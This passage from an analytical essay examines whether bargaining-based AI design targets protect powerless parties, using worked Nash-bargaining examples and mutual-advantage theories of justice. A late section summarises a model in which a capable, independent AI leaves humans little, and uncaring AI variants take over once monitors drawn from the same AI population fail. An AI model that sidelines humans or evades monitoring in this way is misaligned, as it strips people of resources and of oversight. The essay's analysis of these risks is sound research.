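Now suppose A finds a better private alternative, perhaps its own AI system, and A's fallback rises from 40 to 46. If nothing else changes, there are still 100 units to divide, and they are worth as much to B and C as before, but the surplus shrinks from 40 to 34.

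| Design | A's fallback is 40 (A / B / C) | A's fallback is 46 (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| C excluded | 60 / 40 / 0 | 63 / 37 / 0 |
| Trustee for C | 53.3 / 33.3 / 13.3 | 57.3 / 31.3 / 11.3 |
| 10 units reserved for C | 55 / 35 / 10 | 58 / 32 / 10 |
| Welfare floor costing 4 units | 58 / 38 / 4 | 61 / 35 / 4 |
| All fallbacks reset to zero | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |

Under the trustee design, C loses 2 units because A has become harder to do without. A gains more from its new strength when C has a trustee (4 units) than when C is absent (3 units), because there are then two other parties to make concessions. The reserved share and the floor protect C from this loss, but A and B still divide everything else according to power. The protection also depends on how the designer defines the share. A share fixed at 10 units stays at 10, whereas a quarter of the surplus, which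 also came to 10 at first, would fall to 8.5.

An impartial social welfare function couldn't respond like this. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, explains that such functions treat individual welfare as the only legitimate basis for comparing two states of the world. How people arrived at that welfare is irrelevant. When A's fallback rises to 46, the old division of 53.3, 33.3 and 13.3 is still available and gives everyone the same welfare as before, so a rule based only on welfare would give no reason to abandon it.

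If A becomes stronger still, with a fallback of 75, the surplus is only 5 units. The trustee then gets C 1.7 units. The reserved share prevents a deal, because it leaves A and B 90 units, less than the 95 they would have without a deal. The floor still allows a deal, in which A and B each gain half a unit. So what the trustee gets for C can shrink almost to nothing, but it never drives A and B away. A fixed protection keeps its value until it exceeds the surplus, and then someone has to impose it.

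A defender of the objection could correctly reply that the trustee's formula ranks outcomes by everyone's welfare, as long as the fallbacks stay at 40, 20 and 0. In this loose sense the trustee's bargain is a social welfare function, at least over the deals that nobody would refuse. But so is the bargain that leaves C out, so the protection isn't what makes the trustee's bargain one. The formula also isn't impartial. If A and B swapped their shares under the trustee's deal, the three welfare levels would be the same, but the formula would rule out the result because A would be below its fallback.

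### Measuring everyone from the same zero

The reset design, by contrast, has a long history as a social welfare function. Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) analysed it in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They assume that some state, called the origin, is among the worst possible for every individual in society. They then list criteria that a reasonable social welfare function should meet, and prove that the only function that meets them all is the one that multiplies together everyone's gains over the origin.

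If the origin in the example is that nobody gets any units, the score of a division is the product of A's, B's and C's shares. Equal division scores about 37,000. The trustee's deal scores about 23,700, the reserved share 19,250 and the floor 8,816. The deal that excludes C scores zero.

The reset design multiplies gains as Nash did, but measures them from an origin that is the same bad state for everyone instead of from each party's disagreement payoff. A can raise its disagreement payoff by building a rival system, but gains nothing from doing so under the reset design, because the formula doesn't depend on what A could do alone.

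The two can be combined by maximising the product of the three shares on condition that nobody gets less than their real fallback. That gives A 40 units and B and C 30 each. A no longer loses by agreeing, but doesn't gain either. If A's fallback rises to 46, however, the split becomes 46, 27 and 27. The condition that keeps A from walking out therefore makes the shares depend on A's power again.

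Designers sometimes reset the baseline without intending anything so drastic. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, writing on moral uncertainty, suggest several reasonably natural disagreement points. One gives each party the worst level available to it, which in this example is zero for everyone, so it produces the equal split. Another picks a party at random and lets that party choose. A, B and C would each take everything if chosen, so each can expect 33.3 units, and no agreement can improve on that for all of them. A third uses something external, such as doing nothing, which might preserve differences in power. The choice between these baselines is technical when the parties are moral theories inside one person's head, but for A and B it determines whether power counts. The moral arguments for choosing a powerless baseline need separate treatment.

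Even a common zero doesn't guarantee that C gets anything. If the designer resets the fallbacks of A and B but leaves C off the list, A and B get 50 each and C gets 0, because the function is impartial only among the people it counts.

The result also depends on how many times C appears on the list of bargainers. Suppose C is really ten animals. With one trustee for the whole group, the animals share 13.3 units. With ten trustees there are twelve bargainers, each gaining 3.3 units, so the animals get 33.3 between them. Resetting all the fallbacks to zero makes this worse for A and B, since the ten trustees would then get 83.3 of the 100 units for the animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash product that raises each party's gain to a power representing its weight. If a designer splits one party into two identical copies and divides the weight between them, the result stays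 the same, but somebody still has to decide whether ten animals should have ten times the weight of one.

The Nash social welfare function is impartial but not utilitarian. Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules that differ only in their aversion to inequality. With no aversion, the rule maximizes the sum of welfare. With moderate aversion, it maximizes the Nash product, and with unlimited aversion, it maximizes the welfare of the worst-off party. In the example, any amount of inequality aversion selects the equal split. If impartial aggregation covers every rule in this family, then the aggregation claim is right about the reset design.

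### Why a weighted sum proves little

Under a fairly weak assumption, any sensible bargain maximises some weighted sum of the parties' welfare. Because a weighted sum aggregates interests, this seems to show that a bargained target was an aggregation rule all along.

Critch proves a version of it for an AI system that two parties build together. A policy is efficient, meaning no other policy is better for both parties, exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. The weights can't be negative, but one of them can be zero. In the proof, each available policy is a point on a graph with one party's expected utility on each axis. Because the system can choose between policies at random, the points form a convex set, a shape with no dents. One can draw a straight line through any point on the outer edge so that the whole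 shape lies on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

If the set of achievable payoffs has a dent, an efficient option may not be the best under any weighted sum. For example, two parties might have to choose, without lotteries, among three options that give them (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The middle option is efficient because each alternative is worse for one party. But no weighted sum selects it. If the weights add up to 1, the middle option scores 0.4, while the favourite option of a party with at least half the weight scores at least 0.5. Allowing a coin toss between the extremes removes the dent and makes the middle option inefficient, since both parties can now expect 0.5.

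The same reasoning applies with three parties, where the line becomes a flat surface, and it covers the bargain that leaves C out. If A and B each have a weight of 1 and C has a weight of 0, the 60–40–0 deal maximises the weighted sum. If C's weight is also 1, the deal still maximises the equally weighted sum of everyone's welfare, even though C gets nothing, because every division of the 100 units adds up to 100. A division that gives everything to A maximises that sum too.

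For the Nash solution one can say exactly what the weights are. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors, which here are the parties' gains. An extra unit of welfare for party i raises the logarithm of its gain at a rate of 1/(u_i − d_i). At the solution no small change can raise the total, so the solution also maximises the weighted sum in which party i's weight is

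1/(u_i − d_i).

In the 60–40 deal both parties gain 20, so both weights are 1/20. A's extra power gets A a larger share of a fixed total but leaves the weights equal. When the edge of the feasible set is curved, power changes the weights as well. Suppose A and B can have any pair of welfare levels whose squares add up to no more than 100. If neither has a fallback, each gets about 7.1 and their weights are equal. If A's fallback rises to 3.5, A gets 8 and B gets 6. Their gains are 4.5 and 6, so the ratio of A's weight to B's is 4 to 3. A's welfare now counts for a third more than B's solely because A has a better fallback.

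The weights also depend on what is feasible. Suppose each unit gives A one point of welfare but gives B only half a point, and neither has a fallback. The Nash solution gives them 50 units each, so A has 50 points and B has 25, and B's weight is twice A's. B's weight is higher because it takes twice as many units to raise B's welfare by a point, not because anyone decided that B is twice as important.

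These weights also make the parties' weighted gains equal, because each party's gain multiplied by its weight is always 1. This should make people wary of reading ethics into the weights. *Between Utilitarianism and Egalitarianism* (2022) credits the game theorist Lloyd Shapley with showing that the Nash solution maximises both a utilitarian and an egalitarian objective. Both descriptions are accurate given the right weights. But Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, points out that this doesn't explain where the weights come from. The formula doesn't help someone looking for a moral answer, because it requires the parties' gains, which are known only once the bargain has been solved.

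### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved a result about weighted sums that goes further than the geometric argument, which concerns one outcome at a time and lets the weights change from one problem to the next. His aggregation theorem covers a ranking of all the options, including lotteries, and produces a single set of weights for the whole ranking.

Greaves states it clearly in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Suppose that the ranking of lotteries by overall goodness and the ranking by goodness for each individual all obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. Then overall goodness is a sum of individual utilities, once we choose a suitable scale for each person.

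The choice of scales can hide unequal weights. Doubling the numbers on A's scale has the same effect as doubling A's weight, so an "unweighted" sum means little without a common scale of welfare. Critics therefore object that Harsanyi showed at most that overall goodness is a weighted sum of well-being. Greaves accepts this, though she defends Harsanyi against a different criticism. An AI target could give A and B a weight of 1 and C a weight of 0.001 and still meet all of Harsanyi's conditions. The conditions give C only a little protection, by ruling out a weight of zero. If two deals are equally good for A and B and one is better for C, the target must prefer that one.

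Equal weights require an additional premise. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) prove two versions of the theorem. In the first, the weights are positive but otherwise unrestricted. The second adds an anonymity condition, under which rearranging the same welfare levels among the same people makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and the weights must then all be equal. The impartiality comes from this condition, which the rest of the theorem does not need.

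Anonymity also requires some scale for measuring each person's preferences. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example in which someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. The first gives four of the children 1,001 toys each, but the fifth child dies. The second gives those four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. Four of the five children prefer the first option, so counting preferences would select it. Peitler and Schlag instead set each person's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1, then add up the scores. Losing one toy lowers a child's score by a tiny fraction of that range, while dying lowers it by nearly all of it. They show that anonymity, together with conditions on rationality, unanimity and relevant information, leads to this rule. The rule has two versions, depending on whether "worst" and "best"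 refer to what is currently available or to everything possible in the setting.

None of this describes a Nash bargain. Peitler and Schlag note that no ranking that obeys the axioms of expected utility theory has the Nash solution as its top choice in general. Even the impartial reset version violates those axioms, which imply that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. Giving A 80 units, B 20 and C nothing scores zero, and so does giving A nothing, B 20 and C 80. But a coin toss between the two gives the parties 40, 20 and 40 in expectation, which scores 32,000.

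Some people will like the coin toss because it gives A and C an equal chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less impressed by this feature of the Nash product, which also treats a toss for the whole pot as no worse than sharing it. They doubt that people who like to share would agree.

D'Aspremont and Mongin discuss Amartya Sen's objection that a rule isn't utilitarian if its weights depend on the utility functions it combines, even if it looks like a weighted sum. The objection bears even more directly on the bargain than on Harsanyi. The weights in a Nash bargain depend on those functions, on the fallbacks and on the feasible set. The result is a weighted sum, but that doesn't make it impartial, and the aggregation claim requires impartiality.

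### How each design scores

Impartial aggregation requires, at a minimum, that an AI target be anonymous, be independent of fallbacks, and include everyone affected.

The 60–40 deal easily meets anonymity alone, because it rewards A's fallback rather than A's identity. Even excluding C can be anonymous in this sense, if A would also be excluded in C's position. D'Aspremont and Mongin's condition is stricter. It concerns only welfare levels, so it effectively requires both anonymity and independence from fallbacks. Scoring these two requirements separately shows where each design falls short.

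| Design | Anonymous | Independent of fallbacks | Includes everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| C excluded | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee for C | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 units reserved for C | If the share is for whoever is powerless | Only C's 10 units | C receives but doesn't bargain |
| Welfare floor | If it covers everyone | Only C's 4 units | Only up to the floor |
| All fallbacks reset to zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |

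The reserved share and the floor include C in a limited way. C gets 10 units from the share even if 5 would have been enough or 50 would have helped much more. A social welfare function would weigh how much each amount would benefit C against what A and B would lose.

The trustee includes C without removing the effect of power. Resetting only A's and B's fallbacks removes that effect but excludes C, giving 50, 50 and 0. So protecting the powerless and ignoring power are separate decisions. The aggregation claim is true when a designer does both, but false for the trustee, the share and the floor.

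This test can't establish why C deserves anything or why A should accept less than 60. The trustee's deal follows power, but A still loses 6.7 units under it, and mutual advantage doesn't justify that loss. So none of these calculations refutes the lost-rationale claim.

### Do people favour the Nash product?

A designer might accept the Nash social welfare function if most people thought it was fair. Moore and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits.

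In one scenario there are three groups of the same size. The first proposal saves one group $51 per medical visit and the other two $1 each. The second saves the first group only $1 but the other two $101 each. The third saves every group $51. Adding up the savings favours the second proposal, with $203 against $153 for the third, while multiplying them favours the third, with 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

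The participants were adults in the United States, 102 in each of four conditions. One group saw only the numbers, while the others also saw a chart showing the sum as an area, a chart showing the product as a volume, or both. When the two rules disagreed, people who saw only numbers gave the product's answer in 116 of 216 responses (54 per cent) and the sum's answer in 37 (17 per cent). With charts, between 67 and 76 per cent of responses matched the product and between 11 and 18 per cent matched the sum. Most responses from people who saw only the area chart still matched the product, although that chart was designed to make the sum's answer stand out.

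The product also beat both a rule based only on the worst-off group and a sum with a penalty for inequality. Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that compared the sum with the product, by Ken Binmore and colleagues in 1993. Participants in that experiment were harder to push towards the sum's answer.

That is fairly good evidence about the choices in the study, with some reservations. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people without charts picked it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Something other than either formula must have guided many of those answers. The researchers doubt that anyone was multiplying in their head. Answers from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, favoured the product rule even more than people's did. But in the simpler set of scenarios where the two rules agreed, they beat chance only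 when the prompt described the steps of the product rule.

The choice of rule may also matter less often than the debate suggests. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets of moral judgements. The two rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5 per cent) from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday dilemmas and the values that bear on them, and in 89 of 12,600 (about 0.7 per cent) from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars.

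The study's main limitation on the question of power is that every group had the same fallback. Participants were therefore judging something very close to Kaneko and Nakamura's social welfare function, which Moore and colleagues cite as the source of their formula. Unequal fallbacks could have reversed the formula's ranking of the second and third proposals. Suppose the two groups that do best under the second proposal could each save $45 a visit without any agreement, while the remaining group could save nothing. Relative to those fallbacks, the second proposal gives gains of 1, 56 and 56, with a product of 3,136. The third gives gains of 51, 6 and 6, with a product of 1,836. The Nash bargain is then the second proposal, which leaves the weakest group with $1. The study doesn't show whether people would still call that the best compromise.

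*Perceptions of Compromise* is a conference version of the study and reports the same preference for the product, so it shouldn't count as independent support. Malter and Metcalfe's later paper, *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, gives evidence against the idea that moral judgement approximates the agreement people would reach by bargaining. They asked participants about two scenarios with a "rational" solution of the kind Nash's theory recommends. More than 80 per cent considered that solution immoral in one scenario, and this was also the most common answer in the other. The published summary refers to both Nash's bargaining solution and Nash equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and the two can lead to very different outcomes. Still, people can recognise that a deal is rational for the parties and think it would be wrong to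 make it.

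## Could the powerful have reasons of their own to protect the powerless?

So far A and B have divided the 100 units only once, and C has been powerless throughout. But people fall ill, grow old and lose wars, so A may someday need the protection it now gives up units to provide. If this gives A and B enough reason to protect C, premise 3 of the objection is false. A and B would then do no better by excluding the powerless, and a designer could defend C's share without appealing to morality.

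Vanderschraaf has worked out this reply in the most detail. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he argues that justice as mutual advantage doesn't need the contribution requirement its critics usually assume, under which only those who add to the surplus have a claim to part of it. He supports this with a game in which self-interested people share with partners who can give them nothing, and he returned to the game in *Strategic Justice*.

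### The Provider-Recipient game

The game in Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) lasts for an indefinite number of rounds. In each round, the members of a community are randomly paired, and one member of each pair is randomly made the provider. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other member, the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole good by rejecting it. An inactive recipient can do neither and gets whatever the provider gives. So an active recipient has some leverage, as B does, while an inactive one is in C's position. Unlike C, though, most members change roles from round to round.

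A provider with an inactive partner is tempted to keep everything, since the partner can't retaliate. In Vanderschraaf's game, the rest of the community retaliates instead. Members start out innocent and become guilty if they offer less than half to an innocent partner. Providers must offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients must accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, even a generous offer. People who are inactive all their lives never provide, so they can't become guilty and always receive half.

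An example shows why self-interested people might want such a rule. Suppose the good is 100 units and a person's utility is the square root of the units they receive, so extra units matter less to someone who already has a lot. (In the earlier examples, utility equalled units.) The community has 100 members, and each round has 50 providers, 30 active recipients and 20 inactive ones. Five of the inactive recipients are inactive for their whole lives. The other 95 members take turns in the remaining roles.

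| What providers do | Average utility of the 95 | Average utility of the permanently inactive five |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 5.3 | 0 |
| Share equally with active partners only | 6.6 | 0 |
| Share equally with everyone | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Share equally with everyone except the five | 7.2 | 0 |

The 95 do better by sharing with everyone than by keeping everything or sharing only with partners who could retaliate. Sharing with everyone works as insurance because they never have a round with nothing, although they receive slightly fewer units on average than if they kept everything (50 instead of 52.6).

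It can also be an equilibrium, because a provider who cheats can lose more later than they gain now. A provider who keeps all 100 units from an inactive partner gets a utility of 10 instead of 7.1. After that, the cheat gets nothing as a recipient, and as a provider can keep the good only when the partner is inactive, so their average utility falls to 2.1 per round. With these numbers, the single gain of 2.9 outweighs the loss of 5 in every later round only if the chance of another round is below about 37 per cent.

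### What the 0.2929 threshold means

Vanderschraaf considers an unlucky member who always meets an inactive partner when it is their turn to provide. Under a rule of sharing with everyone, this member gives up half of every good they produce, although none of their partners could have forced them to share. He finds that the member still does better under this rule than under one that covers only active recipients, if they are themselves inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

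Square-root utility gives exactly this number. Let p be the fraction of rounds in which the person is inactive, and suppose they provide in all the others. If everyone shares with everyone, the person gets √50, about 7.07, in every round. If providers share only with active partners, the person gets 10 when providing and 0 when inactive, for an average of 10(1 − p). The two rules are equally good for the person when p is 1 − 1/√2, or 0.2929. Above that, the person needs help often enough to do better when everyone shares with everyone.

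The threshold depends on how much people mind going without. If utility equalled the number of units, this person would benefit from sharing only if they were inactive more than half the time. Someone who is confident of staying active, or who doesn't mind risk, gains little from sharing.

### People who will never provide

Eriksson accepts that Vanderschraaf has shown something important, but thinks this is the wrong case to test. The vulnerability objection concerns people who are inactive close to 100 per cent of the time. If the others can identify these people, they can do better still by sharing equally among themselves and giving them nothing. In the example, this raises the average utility of the 95 from 7.1 to 7.2, because they keep all the insurance they will ever use and stop supporting five people who can't reciprocate.

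The same system of punishment could enforce the exclusion. The community would only have to stop treating refusing to share with those five as an offence. As Eriksson notes, the right punishments can make almost any behaviour stable among self-interested people. Vanderschraaf still has to explain why such people would set up punishments for neglecting someone who will never be useful to them.

Excluding the permanently inactive requires telling them apart from the temporarily inactive. If nobody could do this, the 95 would have to help all the inactive or none, and they would choose to help all. A fallible test also weakens the case for exclusion, because refusing someone who is only briefly inactive hurts that person more than it benefits the provider. With the numbers above, exclusion is no longer worthwhile once the test wrongly turns away nearly a quarter of the temporarily inactive.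 This gives the powerful a selfish reason for broad protection, but Eriksson thinks the permanently and severely disabled are usually rather easy to identify, and animals are even easier.

Eriksson considers several ways in which people who seem unable to contribute might contribute after all. A person who can't walk is much less disabled in a town full of ramps, but self-interested people who can walk will pay for ramps only if they get back more than the ramps cost. Disabled people might make a society more trusting, but other people can do that too. They might also give love and care to those who provide for them. Eriksson finds this an unattractive basis for justice, partly because some people have nobody around them whom any sane person would love. It would also give providers alarming power over people whose food depended on making their providers feel loved.

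Another suggestion is that even a severely disabled person can contribute by obeying the law. But someone who could do very little damage by breaking the law offers others little by obeying it. Eriksson concludes that the important distinction is whether people leave more for everyone else than they take, not whether they contribute at all. Eriksson (2024) reviewed the replies again in a Swedish article and still thought that none of them solved the problem.

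### Is it still mutual advantage?

Vanderschraaf can answer that he only set out to show what self-interested people could agree to. Sharing with everyone does leave contributors better off than sharing with nobody, but as with A's 55 units, they could do better still. Eriksson thinks that if people choose the less profitable agreement, a mutual-advantage theorist has to explain what those people gain by it or admit that they have some other motive.

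Vanderschraaf in effect replaces the contribution requirement with a weaker one, that people must contribute if they can. Eriksson finds this promising as a theory of justice. But to her its underlying idea seems to be that everyone should get a share unless they refuse to take part, which depends very little on mutual advantage. She adds that Vanderschraaf himself criticises Gauthier for putting moral assumptions into the starting point of a bargain.

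The weaker requirement also leaves it unclear who is covered. Vanderschraaf argues that without a contribution requirement the benefits of justice might have to extend to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures, and that the theory therefore "threatens to be too inclusive". A designer who wants to protect animals may welcome this, but A's and B's interests don't determine which creatures should count as innocent recipients. In *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf expects that communities will probably limit membership to humans anyway, because species is such a conspicuous dividing line.

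Sugden reaches a similar conclusion with his own game, based on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too ill or injured to work, the others took up a collection. In each period of the game, one randomly chosen worker falls sick and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers who refuse lose their good standing, and nobody has to help them until they contribute again. If the game is likely enough to continue, contributing is in everyone's interest.

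Sugden then adds people who fall sick as often as the others but can never contribute, and lets them keep their good standing. If there aren't too many of them, the practice is still stable, and everyone able to contribute still prefers it to having no collections. But Sugden denies that the relationship between these people and the contributors is mutually advantageous. He imagines the practice growing out of small agreements between pairs of workers, each of whom might need the other, and nobody would make such an agreement with a person who could never help in return. Sugden thinks the contributors might include people who can't contribute anyway, out of humanity.

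Sugden separates the reason for starting a practice from the reason for keeping to it. Once everyone expects a rule that protects the vulnerable, each person may have a selfish reason to obey it, even if no selfish reason explains why the community adopted it. This could help an AI designer who worries about compliance. But it only discourages individuals from breaking the rule on their own. A and B can still agree to change the rule together, and both would gain, as the analysis of the core showed.

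### Impossible, uncertain or unlikely?

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) separates three objections that critics tend to treat as one: that mutual advantage can't possibly protect the vulnerable, that it can protect them but doesn't guarantee that it will, and that it probably won't.

Vanderschraaf's game refutes the claim of impossibility, since one counterexample is enough. Van Schoelandt concedes that defenders of mutual advantage can't guarantee protection and so must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. How likely protection is depends on the facts, including the conditions that make people vulnerable or able to cooperate. The prospects are good for people who are only temporarily vulnerable. Sleeping people can't contribute or retaliate, but hardly any society holds that they lose their claims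 to justice while they sleep.

Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, thinks the game doesn't answer the original objection. The game establishes that justice as mutual advantage can show concern for the vulnerable in some situations, but the objection is that it should show equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. A designer who wants only a welfare floor can drop the requirement of equality, which goes well beyond a floor. But the game still doesn't establish concern in all relevant situations, and this matters because an AI target may have to work in conditions its designer didn't foresee.

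Van Schoelandt also points out that the vulnerable might receive benefits that contributors owe only to one another. If A protects C because A and B have promised each other insurance, A wrongs B by breaking the promise, but it isn't clear that A wrongs C.

### Insuring against a loss of power

AI could make many more people fear becoming powerless. A government or company that controls advanced AI today might lose it to a rival, and people in general might lose power to AI systems. A and B could therefore want an AI target that protects the powerless in case they become powerless themselves.

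Suppose that reserving 10 units for the powerless leaves A with 5 fewer, as before, and that A would receive those 10 units if it lost its power. If A cares only about the average number of units it gets, it gains from reserving them when its chance of losing power is above one in three. If A has the square-root utility from the game, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough. That doesn't seem too high an estimate of the risk for anyone in a race to build advanced AI.

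But A doesn't have to insure C to insure itself. A and B could reserve the 10 units for *former bargainers* who have lost their power. As long as both stayed powerful, they would keep their original 60 and 40 units. If A lost its power, it wouldn't have to share the 10 units with C. This policy is better for both A and B than one that covers all the powerless, and C gets nothing from it. This is the last row of the table again, with current power as the test of who qualifies.

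A also has to worry about whether this insurance will be honoured. Van Schoelandt notes that justice as mutual advantage has to ensure that insurance companies honour their contracts. Once A has lost its power, there may be nobody who can make the new holder of that power honour the arrangement.

### When AI no longer needs people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies a case where humanity as a whole could end up in C's position. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to test some people's hope that humans and AI systems will always need each other, and that exchange will therefore keep the relationship good for both. The AI in this model is a party to the bargain with its own goals, unlike a system built to carry out a bargain between people.

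Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, with x going to humans and 1 − x to the AI. The AI makes the resources humans use more productive. If those resources become five times as productive, humans need only 0.2 of the unit to live as well as they did before AI. The AI's output depends on its capability, κ, and its independence from humans, θ. Independence is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep if humans stopped supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure, so an AI with θ = 1 doesn't need humans.

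An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only in return for what they supply. On its own it produces κθ. If it gives humans x, enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). Giving them x is worthwhile only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most they can get is 1 − θ. In the example, where humans need 0.2, exchange can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.8, assuming 0.2 is also enough to keep them working. Capability (κ) cancels out of the comparison, so the AI's reason to trade depends on whether it still needs people.

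People may end up worse off than before the AI existed, even while it depends on them. A bargain guarantees them only their disagreement payoff, which conflict or competition with the AI could push below their old standard of living. Suppose a tenth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and they would do even worse by refusing. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will then give them little more than that tenth, which in Mohseni's model is worth about 62 per cent of what they had before AI. Both sides would prefer this deal to conflict, so people would accept it.

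Being needed as a group may not help individuals either. If the AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. The destitute B who got 30 units in an earlier example would have got much less if A could have replaced B with someone else.

People can also gain leverage if they can harm the AI's interests. When the AI is fully independent, people who need 0.2 of the resources can get them only if they can threaten to destroy more than 0.2 of what the AI could produce. A threat of fixed size becomes relatively smaller as the AI becomes more capable. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship based only on such threats as mutualism, since the AI would do better without humans.

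Without leverage, people have to rely on the AI's care for them. Mohseni represents care as α, the weight that the AI gives to the human payoff, with 1 − α left for its own goal. For a fully independent AI to leave humans better off than before, α must be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H),

where x_h is the share humans need and b_H is their payoff before AI, about 0.63 in the model. The top of the fraction is the output that the AI gives up by leaving humans their share. If x_h is 0.2 and κ is 10, α must be at least 0.76. If κ is 1,000, it must be at least 0.997. The exact values depend on the units, but with x_h fixed the required care approaches 1 as capability grows.

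This last result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. If the AI's goals can be satisfied, or if it raises human productivity as fast as its own capability grows, imperfect care may be enough. Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, but new tasks for people might keep appearing. An AI that needs nothing from people might also not want anything they have, in which case it could leave them alone and they would keep what they had before.

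### Can today's bargainers buy protection for later?

Mohseni's results give present bargainers a good reason to want insurance, but also reasons to doubt that it will work. In one version of the model, humans can halt the transition to more capable, independent AI. They do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than they are now, even when some division of the later gains would have been better for both sides. A promise from the AI about its future terms would solve this problem only if the promise could bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore thinks people should build such commitments while they can still halt the transition.

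Care may not last either. Suppose that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and that those that care about humans leave them 20 per cent. Variants that leave humans nothing will spread faster unless penalties take at least 20 per cent of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of these uncaring variants and take 80 per cent of their resources, the expected penalty is 40 per cent, and the uncaring variants die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as uncaring variants spread. With these numbers, the uncaring variants take over once they make up more than half.

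The danger exists even if AI remains a tool. Mohseni writes that the people who control it then take its place in the model, and α becomes their care for everyone else. A could be one of those people, and B could be a country whose workers A no longer needs. B then has a strong, selfish reason to demand a welfare floor in the AI target now, while A still needs B's agreement. A has the same reason if it isn't sure it will stay in control. So premise 3 is false for a floor that protects people who have power today and may lose it.

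### Would this protect animals?

A present bargainer can become ill, poor or politically irrelevant, but can't become a cow, so insurance gives A and B no direct reason to cover animals, just as it gave the 95 no reason to cover the five. The same goes for people who will be born in 2150, because someone alive today may depend in old age on people who are now children, but almost certainly not on anyone born then.

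In Mohseni's model, the AI cares about the human payoff, so animals benefit from its care only if humans want them to. Mohseni also mentions horses as an example of what can happen to a party that is no longer needed. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. People who read this as a warning about their own future have a reason to make sure that AI cares about humans, but that doesn't give them a reason to make it care about horses.

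Vanderschraaf's game suggests how this reason could extend to animals. In the game, people who refuse to share with the innocent lose their own claim to help. If a future AI, or whoever controlled it, judged people by how they had treated animals, people would be prudent to treat animals well now. But this works only if the powerful party counts animals among the innocent, and nobody could force it to. It could just as easily adopt a rule that covered only humans, or no rule of this kind. The case for protecting some AI systems is slightly better. A system that can refuse nothing today may have powerful successors, which makes it a little like a child who will one day be a provider, but only if those successors care how people treated it.

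A and B might also choose broad protection because they couldn't write a narrower version that would reliably cover them. Someone who fears that a future ruler will redefine "human" or "former bargainer" could prefer a floor for every being that can suffer. This selfish reason to include animals can't be ruled out. But a ruler willing to redefine "human" could presumably redefine "suffer" too. A floor that covers billions of animals would also take far more resources than one that covers only people, which gives A and B a reason to look hard for the narrower wording.

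### What if the powerful simply care?

If A and B are fond of C, mutual advantage can justify C's share in the ordinary way. Van Schoelandt notes that Vanderschraaf's version of the theory allows for such altruism.

A bargain can also help people act on their concern for others. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, and each values C's utility half as much as its own, with square-root utilities again. If each decides separately how much to give C, each leaves some of the giving to the other, and C gets about 11 units in total. If they agree to give equal amounts, they will give C about 33 in total. Both prefer this, so protecting C is a mutually advantageous deal here.

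How much C gets depends heavily on how much the powerful care about C. If each of them values C's utility a tenth as much as its own, even the joint agreement gives C only about 2 units. Eriksson makes the related point that parents' love may protect a disabled child only while the parents are alive. Bargainers can also have hostile preferences, and some versions of mutual advantage explicitly allow for envy and hate.

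Caring can also be a weakness in a negotiation. Gauthier saw that people can exploit one another's fellow-feeling. If only B cares about C, A can make B give up part of B's own share to protect C, and may demand more by threatening to treat C badly.

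## Can the protections be fixed before the bargaining begins?

A designer could defend C's 10 units by saying that they belong to C before the bargaining starts. When A sells B a house, property law has already settled that A can sell the house but not the neighbour's garden. A and B might both gain by dividing up the garden too, but nobody thinks this makes the sale less advantageous to them. Likewise, if the 10 units are already C's, A and B have only 90 units to divide, and the 60–40 deal was never available. They both still gain by agreeing, and they can't do better by dropping C, because that wouldn't free up any units.

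The reply is stronger than it may look, because every bargain needs some rules before it starts. A's fallback is worth 40 units only if B can't take them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social contracts also need rules for reaching agreement, and that these rules must come from outside the contract. The usual first rule is a ban on force and fraud. A designer who reserves something for C is therefore adding to an existing set of rules.

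Deciding what belongs on the list is much harder. James Buchanan, Gauthier and Rawls disagreed about how much the starting point of a social contract should reflect people's actual power.

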